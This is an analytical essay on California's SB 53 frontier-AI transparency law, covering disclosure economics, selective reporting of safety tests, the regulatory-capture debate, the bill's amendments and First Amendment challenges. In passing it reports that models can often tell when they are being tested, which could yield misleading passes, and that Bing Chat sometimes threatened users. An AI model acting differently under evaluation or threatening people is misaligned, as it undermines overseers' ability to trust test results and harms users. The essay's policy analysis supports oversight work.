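The unraveling result assumes that a firm may be vague but cannot lie, which in practice means that someone must be able to check its claims. Only the company itself can check many of the claims about a frontier model, and this is the main objection from critics of SB 53.

Readers must also know that the firm has the information. A developer that publishes nothing about a danger may have found something alarming or may never have looked, and a reader who cannot tell which has less reason to assume the worst. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk. If a developer commits to a test in its framework but leaves it out of its transparency report, an attentive reader can notice the omission.

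Readers may not be suspicious enough even when they know that a firm is withholding something. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

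In the three-firm example, suppose publishing is free but buyers still credit every silent firm with 60 after the safest one has published. The middle firm then gains nothing by publishing, and the least safe firm earns 60 by staying silent, twice what it would earn if buyers knew the truth. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". The finding about feedback is discouraging for catastrophic risk, because people can't learn from catastrophes that have not happened, whereas diners who misjudge a restaurant's silence about its hygiene may learn from a few bad meals.

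Finally, the audience has to act on what is disclosed. Most people hurt by an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid would not be the developer's customers, so they would have no purchase to withhold. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and reduces expected harm by 100, of which only 5 would fall on customers. Society would gain 80, but fully informed customers thinking only of themselves would pay at most 5 for the safeguard. Some might prefer to do without it, since a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block harmless ones.

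Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a related difference between seat belts and AI. Drivers can greatly reduce their own danger by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can "opt out" of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

Customers have a much stronger interest in everyday failures, such as a model that leaks their data or gives wrong answers, but SB 53's frameworks do not have to cover those. The law thus requires the most disclosure about the dangers over which ordinary customers exert the least pressure. Pressure has to come more from people willing to act for others, such as employees with a conscience, reporters and independent researchers, and from organisations with a large stake of their own, such as a utility that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks. They can only influence a company that values what they can take away, such as its staff, its reputation or its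 standing with officials.

### Why a developer might ask for the mandate

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published two months before the company endorsed the bill, proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they comply with it, and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The company opposed rigid government standards, arguing that AI changes so quickly that evaluation methods become obsolete within months. It said that its plan would help the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, and would prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful.

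In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reprinted, Anthropic also warned that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less as their models grew stronger. It said the law would let them compete on a "level playing field", a phrase Senator Wiener's office also used for the bill.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race to the top. If the market reliably rewarded companies for being open about safety, competition would not tempt them to cut back. Anthropic's letter suggests that a company that discloses alone may put itself at a disadvantage, even if every company would accept the duty as long as its rivals shared it. The two views are compatible if the market rewards openness only when readers can compare every company, but then the law would have to require disclosure before the race could start.

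A sceptic will point out that the rules would cost Anthropic little. Anthropic wrote in its letter that they would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". In the three-firm example, a mandate leaves the safest firm's earnings at 70, while the middle firm loses 5 and the least safe firm loses 35. A leading company may favour such a law because it burdens rivals.

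David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it sought rules to serve its own interests (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks said that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, he called the company's support for SB 53 a practical step while federal regulation stalled, and pointed out that the bill targeted only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He had earlier told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

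Most of Sacks's charge does not apply to SB 53, because the law's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from its main duties and civil penalties. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of about $100 million, which would have covered more firms. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Unlike Sacks, they objected that it was too lenient on small developers, since a small company can also build a dangerous model.

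Anthropic's later proposals fit less well with the suspicion that it only wants rules it already meets, because the proposed rules could cost the company a good deal. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and called for giving the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The Anthropic (2026) framework published with it would require independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports and scale penalties to global revenue.

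But stricter rules can still favour a company that can meet them more easily than its rivals. Sacks repeated the charge in this form in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict regulation that only it could easily satisfy, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

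Outsiders cannot determine Anthropic's motives, and the case for a disclosure mandate does not depend on them. In the three-firm example, the least safe firm improves because buyers can see its safety level, whatever the leading firm's reasons for supporting the law.

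## The view that disclosure without standards yields boilerplate and self-serving assessments

The least safe firm in that example improves because buyers can see how safe it is. Under SB 53, buyers see only what the developer writes about its safety, based on tests and thresholds that the developer chose. Most critics in this part of the debate favour disclosure, but they object that California required it without standards for what companies must report or independent checks on whether the reports are true.

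### What the working group recommended and what passed

The working group (Bommasani and colleagues) wrote that companies should publish information "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers", and that governments need robust ways to verify safety claims independently.

SB 53's findings call for standardised and objective reporting, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. On standards, the bill requires only that a developer describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. A developer can apparently meet that requirement whichever standards it adopts or rejects.

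The same committee added third-party audits to the bill in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", which they would then have to publish and follow. From 2030, auditors would have checked whether they did. Legislators deleted the audits in late August, which left the bill's enforcement more "trust" than "verify", according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

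More amendments followed on 5 September. The table lists the main changes, as the Assembly committee and the SF Public Press, a San Francisco news outlet, described them.

| Subject | Earlier version of the bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Public | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
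| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Materially false or misleading statements | Illegal | Legal if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updates to the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General could make them by regulation | The Department of Technology can only recommend them to the legislature |
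| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

One amendment broadened the law by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or injuries to 50. A spokesman for Senator Wiener said the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the SF Public Press asked who had made particular edits and why, the senator's office said it could not answer.

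In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called the law a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a national model, chiefly because it lacks verification and standards. ARI also quoted Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

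### Binding promises and vague wording

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives the company a reason to be cautious about what it promises. Suppose one company promises six specific safeguards for a risky model and puts five in place, while another promises two and delivers both. Only the first company has violated the law, even though it has done more for safety.

A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise "appropriate mitigations" and leave out the number. If the Attorney General does not challenge that phrase once, other companies have a good reason to copy it. Boilerplate can spread this way without anyone intending to deceive, and companies in other fields have had similar incentives.

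ARI argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. The statute itself does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it discovers in a model that people are already using. The legislature states in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no general duty to do so.

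An Attorney General might reply that an empty framework violates the statute, which requires the company to describe how it applies safeguards. A framework that is thin but not empty would be harder to challenge, because the statute sets no minimum.

Supporters of disclosure answer that readers can see when a framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for scoring the published documents so that outsiders can track whether a company's practices improve or regress between versions. If one company publishes detailed capability thresholds, its rivals will find it harder to claim that such commitments are impractical. ARI accepts that SB 53 lets experts criticise companies' practices in this way.

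This reply works well against a company whose framework is much vaguer than its rivals'. It is weaker if all the companies use the same general wording, because then none stands out. A low score also shows only that a company has promised little. A careful developer with cautious lawyers may publish the same sentence as a careless developer, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

Transformer also suggests that courts might judge developers by their published policies. A company that falls far below its rivals' stated practice would then face more legal risk. But the prospect of lawsuits gives every developer's lawyers another reason to keep the policies general, and if they all succeed, courts will infer a low standard from them.

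### Claims that nobody can check

The result that firms reveal their safety levels one after another assumes that they cannot lie. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the case where an informed party can say anything without penalty and the listener knows that their interests differ. They showed that the informed party can still convey some information, but only in coarse categories, and that the number of possible categories falls as the two parties' interests diverge.

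Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. An official decides how much freedom to give the developer, on the same scale, and wants it to match the model's safety. The developer always wants 10 points more. If the official believed exact figures, a developer with a model at 50 would report 60. The official would learn to subtract 10, the developer would respond by adding 20, and soon the official could learn nothing about safety from the reported figures.

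A less precise report can still be credible. A developer could say only "low" if its model is below 30 and "high" otherwise. An official who hears "low" assumes the average for that range, 15, and one who hears "high" assumes 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants a freedom of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers with models below 30 do better by saying "low" and those with models above 30 by saying "high", so the reports are truthful. However, the official can't distinguish a model at 35 from a model at 95.

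More generally, let *b* be the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the scale. The maximum number of categories is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. A gap of 5 points allows three categories, and a gap of 10 allows two. At 25 points or more there is only one, so the report carries no information.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote in its 2025 comments on the working group's draft that high-level summaries, such as a rating of a model's overall risk as "low" or "medium", have little value on their own. Researchers can't use them, and officials can't tell how much weight they deserve.

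CDT argued that even an honest company may test badly because the science of testing is so young. It cited the research group Epoch AI, which tested OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and got a substantially different result from OpenAI's own. CDT therefore wanted companies to publish enough detail for experts to "analyze, critique, and replicate" their tests, but SB 53 requires only summaries.

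The law penalizes misleading statements. If a company reports that its model answered 12 of 50 dangerous questions when the true number was 30, its own records can prove the statement false. For facts like this, the penalty brings disclosure closer to the case in which firms cannot lie.

The ban is a much weaker check on a judgement such as "the remaining risk is low". Competent people can disagree about such a judgement, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a developer who turns out to be wrong. Officials will often want to rely on this judgement more than any other.

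The state also has to find out that a statement is false. ARI notes that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 also gives the state no authority to review what companies redact, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety plans, according to the SF Public Press. A prosecutor might still obtain the unredacted text in a lawsuit, since companies must keep it for five years, but would first need grounds to sue.

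### Choosing which tests to report

A company can also mislead using only true statements. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test, and its developer tries five independent tests. The chance that it fails all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the developer has about an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

Assessments can be self-serving without anyone intending it. A team may decide that a failed test had a flaw, write a better one, and stop once the result looks sensible, and each step may be defensible on its own.

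The effect on readers can be large. Suppose half of all models are safe, and any one test passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time. If the developer runs a single test and reports a pass, the chance that the model is safe rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the developer runs several tests and reports only one pass, that pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

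| Tests tried, with one pass reported | Chance that an unsafe model has a pass to report | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

After ten attempts, the reported pass is almost worthless as evidence. Real tests overlap, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the next, which usually makes the effect smaller than in the table. But a reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer tried can't tell which row applies.

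Researchers call leaving disappointing results unpublished a "file-drawer" problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for fuller reporting of AI tests, includes two relevant questions: whether the developer left out a test's results for earlier versions of the model, and whether the published results come from a version other than the one released. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to answer either.

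The developer also decides how rigorous each test is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that arguments for a frontier model's safety typically rest on its inability to do the dangerous thing. So a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability will tend to produce reassuring evidence. Companies also use different methods to test for the same danger, as CDT points out, so outsiders can't simply compare their results.

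Publication offers some protection. CDT expects developers to be more reluctant to skip an important test if they have to admit it in public, and Epoch's result shows that outsiders sometimes catch a discrepancy. But Epoch was testing mathematics. To repeat a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, an outsider may need questions the developer has good reason to keep secret and a version of the model without its safeguards. Public readers are also much less likely to discover a strong test that a company left out than to expose a weak one that it published.

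Another reply, from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), is that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain when several documents have to agree. The paper proposes aligning a model's documentation with its usage policy and licence. SB 53 creates a similar overlap between the framework, the transparency report and the confidential summaries for the state. An employee or official who sees more than one of them may spot a contradiction, although the same company writes all three.

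### When a thorough search looks worse

If two models each have ten dangerous capabilities, one laboratory may search hard and find eight while the other makes a modest effort and finds two. When both publish their findings, the first model looks four times as dangerous to a reader who counts them.

The models are equally dangerous, but the first laboratory is better placed to make its model safe because it can build safeguards against eight of the ten capabilities. Two remain undiscovered in its model, compared with eight in the other laboratory's. If customers and journalists reward the shorter list, reputational pressure will favour the laboratory that looked less carefully.

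CDT warned that companies may see disclosing hazardous capabilities as a risk to their reputation, and that they may be more tempted to go back on transparency commitments as models become more capable. More capable models may also earn more, which would make any delay for testing more expensive.

SB 53 would stop the second laboratory from hiding what its official assessments found, but it would not make the laboratory look further. Fear of an accident gives the developer some reason to search, but that reason is weakest for disasters that would mostly harm other people.

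Readers could compare disclosures more fairly if they knew how hard each laboratory had looked for dangers. Suppose one laboratory found eight in 100 tests and another found two in 20 equally demanding tests. The second model looks safer by the number of dangers found, but not by the rate, which is 10% against 8% for the first. SB 53 doesn't require developers to say how many tests they ran or how much time they spent. A specialist may recognise a long list of dangers as a sign of diligence, but a headline writer probably won't. None of the usual defences of disclosure fully answers this objection.

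### Transparency washing

If these incentives prevail, they will lead to transparency washing, which CDT describes as token disclosures that place no real burden on developers and create no real accountability. The related term "safetywashing" refers to companies appearing safe by meeting formal measures that do little to improve safety.

CDT thinks disclosure without standards is actively harmful. Legislators have limited time and political will for AI, so a weak transparency rule can use up attention that a better proposal needs. This argument counts against SB 53 only if a stronger bill could have passed instead, and Newsom had vetoed a stronger one a year earlier.

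The most systematic version of the criticism concerns a different law. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined rules on training data, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of the datasets they used. Five of the ten authors, Bommasani among them, had also worked on the California report, so this is criticism from people who want transparency to succeed. They describe three fallacies, each of which consists in overlooking a gap:

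- The specification gap lies between a law's goals and the information it requires. AB 2013 makes developers state whether their datasets include personal information, for instance, but a high-level summary does not let people check for their own.
- The enforcement gap lies between what companies must disclose and any means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate.
- The impact gap lies between disclosure and real changes in what developers do or what the public understands.

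SB 53 also has a specification gap, since its findings call for standardised reporting but its provisions let each developer choose the form. The enforcement gap applies only in part. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can seldom confirm what a model was trained on, because a model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it. Outsiders can at least partly test what a released model can do, so a false claim about its abilities is easier to catch. Claims about what happened inside the company, such as which tests it ran or how it protects the model's weights, are about as hard to check as claims about training data.

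The working group's answer to the charge of transparency washing relied on clear standards and a plan for using the disclosed information. SB 53 sets no such standards, and the size of the impact gap depends on whether anyone acts on what companies publish.

### Whether standards could wait

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was too early for standards, because a bad standard might have entrenched immature science. Bommasani and colleagues called current methods of testing AI models "nascent and ad hoc". They warned that multiple-choice exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what models can do in practice. If California had required every developer to report its models' scores on such an exam, the scores would have been easy to compare but might have meant little.

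They also reported evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. A single compulsory test that models recognised could have given every developer the same misleading pass. With a variety of tests, one is more likely to reveal the danger.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it to the SF Public Press on similar grounds. He called its transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" and said "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

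This is a good argument against writing a particular test or pass mark into a statute, but a poor one against reporting rules, such as a duty to say how many tests a company ran and on which version of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations go wrong, recommends that evaluators decide in advance how many attempts they will make and then report that number. Such a rule would remain useful whichever tests turn out to be best.

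Waiting to set standards can also make them harder to choose. Officials will need evidence about which tests should become standards, and under SB 53 much of it must come from the companies' own reports. If two developers use different tests and report only summaries, officials may be unable to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from the tests.

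## Two further objections: that disclosure delays protection, and that it costs too much

People stay exposed to a danger while officials collect evidence about it, so some critics fear that collecting evidence will become an excuse for delaying real protection. Business groups complained that SB 53 requires too much of developers and puts their secrets at risk, and one developer is arguing in court that a similar law violates its freedom of speech.

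### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that officials neglect whatever is hardest to prove. Their examples include Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 and a 2024 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress telling him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

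They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies decide which of their failures to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

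Researchers outside the companies often depend on those companies too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

Even unbiased researchers would find some dangers hard to measure, and rare disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks of this kind, so a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety.

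The history of other industries gives a further reason for suspicion. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco advised Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". A 1990 paper described the science of climate change as too uncertain to justify "drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these two passages and one from the Lofgren letter without labels, and invite readers to guess which is which.

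The resemblance is striking but proves little, because someone who honestly thought a rule premature would use the same words as someone paid to delay it, and sometimes the rule is premature. The paper itself warns against treating everyone who calls for more evidence as one group.

Casper and his co-authors are harsher about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Bommasani, Li and 15 others asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" rules. They call its milestones for researchers and policymakers "unworkably vague" and object that it did not disclose that five of its authors, including Li, had ties to for-profit companies. A later note on the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Five of the 17, including Bommasani and Li, later worked on the California report.

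### Where the critics and the working group agree

The two sides want similar laws despite this disagreement. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. Their argument that limited evidence is a reason to act applies to process regulation.

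That is close to the working group's position. The paper, published in February 2025, thanks Bommasani for discussions. That June, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "multiple forms of evidence-generating policy" for California. The disagreement is over how much evidence-gathering the law should require and whether disclosure alone is enough for now.

SB 53 contains roughly half of the paper's 15 proposals, at least in part. It covers internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It leaves out government registration of models, mandatory third-party assessments, regular reports on how people use a released model, and the authorities' access to unredacted documents. Most of the missing proposals would let someone other than the developer produce or check the evidence.

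The paper also gives a reason to think that a duty to document can create evidence as well as reveal it. Lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down. A 2016 guide describes an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The guide warns that the email may later implicate the company in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, a prudent company may prefer not to have any. SB 53 limits this option for large developers by requiring them to follow their published procedures for assessing risk.

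### What waiting costs

The earlier calculation of disclosure's value assumed that evidence arrives before any harm occurs. In that calculation, a serious risk had a 20% chance of being real and would do 40 units of harm if unchecked, and a rule to prevent it cost 10 units. Perfect evidence was therefore worth 6 units.

Let *d* be the share of the harm that occurs before the evidence arrives. If the risk is real, society loses 40*d* while it waits, then pays 10 for a rule that prevents the rest. The expected loss is 0.2 × (40*d* + 10) = 2 + 8*d*. It was 8 without evidence, so the evidence is worth 6 − 8*d*. Perfect evidence is therefore worth 2 if half the harm comes first, and nothing if three quarters does, because the remaining harm then equals the cost of preventing it.

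In that example the policymaker would not have adopted the rule anyway, so late evidence is useless but harmless. Waiting does harm when the policymaker already has enough reason to act. If the chance of a real risk is 30%, adopting the rule at once costs 10, while waiting for perfect evidence costs 0.3 × (40*d* + 10) = 3 + 12*d*.

| Share of the harm that comes before the evidence | Expected loss from waiting, 20% chance of a real risk | Expected loss from waiting, 30% chance of a real risk |
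|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| One quarter | 4 | 6 |
| One half | 6 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 12 |
| *Best choice without evidence* | *8 (no rule)* | *10 (rule at once)* |

In the last column, acting at once is better than waiting only if more than about 58% of the harm comes before the evidence. So the delay objection is strongest for dangers that are fairly likely and could arrive suddenly, which is how many of the people most worried about AI describe its dangers. It is weak for dangers that build up slowly enough for a government to respond partway through.

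California has already waited, since SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047 and the state's first annual summaries are not due until 2027. But a disclosure law does not require waiting. A legislature can require reports and adopt a protective rule in the same session, then relax the rule if the reports are reassuring. The danger is political, as CDT warned, because a disclosure law may use up legislators' attention, although some later laws go beyond disclosure.

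### The business groups' complaints

In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which wanted SB 53 amended.

Several of their complaints were about the burden on developers. They thought quarterly reports on the risks of internal use were unnecessary. They warned that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also wanted a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.

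The statute's terms address some of these objections. The quarterly schedule is only a default, and $1 million is the maximum penalty. An incident report needs only "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later. But the final law has no grace period, so a company that makes an honest mistake has to rely on the Attorney General's restraint.

The letter, as reprinted, gives no figure for the cost of compliance. If, hypothetically, the work took ten full-time employees at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.03% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A fixed cost like this is hardest on the smallest firms, but SB 53 spares them most of it. For large firms, the working group's reply that they already hold the information is somewhat persuasive. Casper and colleagues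 add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases, the most burdensome measures on their list.

Companies may worry more about consequences of disclosure, such as lawsuits or stricter rules, than about the paperwork. Casper and his co-authors accept that these consequences could hurt the industry. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that a democracy should not be shielded from such information.

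### Secrets

The business groups also feared that criminals and foreign adversaries would target the Office of Emergency Services, since it would hold summaries of the risks inside every leading developer. This concern is reasonable because, although SB 53 requires the office to guard against intruders, a legal requirement cannot guarantee good computer security.

In support, the groups quoted the working group's advice that companies should disclose "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" carefully, first warning those who can fix them. That advice is about when to disclose particular flaws more widely. SB 53 requires summaries and keeps them confidential, as the working group proposed for sensitive material.

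They also objected to justifying redactions, and would have preferred no duty to disclose trade secrets or security information. Readers could not then tell whether a company had left something out or had nothing to report. A brief note that a passage is missing, and why, shows readers the omission and reveals little of the protected information.

Companies can also object to disclosure on constitutional grounds. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains the company's argument that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the taking of private property. SB 53 looks less exposed to that argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets. But redaction does not address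 xAI's other main claim, that the state is compelling it to speak.

### Compelled speech

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to a disclosure law often depends on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe how the tests differ in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
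| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the law dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Compelled commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

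The most important precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and on what they did about posts in those categories. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had.

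The appeals court disagreed and ordered a preliminary injunction against those provisions. It accepted that a platform's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech, but held that a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". When California called the law a mere transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the provisions could survive it. They left open whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

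A second ruling, on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, is closer to SB 53's subject. The Act required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The Ninth Circuit found this main requirement unconstitutional because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful material, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief against the law.

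AI disclosure has done better so far. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

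xAI appealed. It argued that "consumer curiosity", in its view the only interest California had put forward, cannot justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief on the other side, which argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

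Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Those two states are in other federal circuits, so the ruling would not bind their courts, though it would give challengers a model. Opponents of the suit quoted in the article thought xAI would probably lose.

### The more a disclosure tells, the easier it is to challenge

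SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgements, and its duty to assess risks and explain how to reduce them resembles the one in the children's law that the Ninth Circuit rejected. California can reply that SB 53 lets developers use their own terms, while AB 587 made companies describe their practices in "language prescribed by the State". The lack of standards that critics object to may therefore help California defend the law on this point.

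Biological weapons are also a less partisan subject than hate speech. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they inform buyers. Supporters of SB 53, however, value its reports mostly as evidence for policymakers about dangers that would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The more the state relies on that purpose, the less the reports look like commercial speech. Sending the reports to officials in confidence would protect secrets, but these rulings do not settle whether it would answer the free-speech objection.

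Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to tie disclosures to products. A duty to report the number of tests, the model version and the scores would fit this advice. The Ninth Circuit mentioned a similar alternative for social media, in which a company would disclose a sample of removed posts without its reasons for removing them, though the court did not promise to uphold such a law. An AI developer could publish sample test questions with the model's answers, except where they would help someone build a weapon. Officials would still not learn from these facts why the company thought the model safe enough to release.

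## Do disclosure laws work in other fields?

For decades, governments have made companies disclose their pollution, their hygiene scores and the risks to their business. The results offer a test of the arguments about SB 53, though scholars interpret them differently. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies. In their account, a policy succeeds when the information changes what readers do, and the readers' response leads companies to change in the way the legislature intended. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the book, many policies fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that such laws release.

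### Toxic chemicals and share prices

The best-known disclosure law is the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Congress created it after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed people living nearby. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of each listed chemical they release, if they make or use more than a threshold amount of it. The EPA publishes the figures, but the law doesn't limit the releases.

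The first figures came out in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day, after allowing for overall market movements. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company the more it polluted. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

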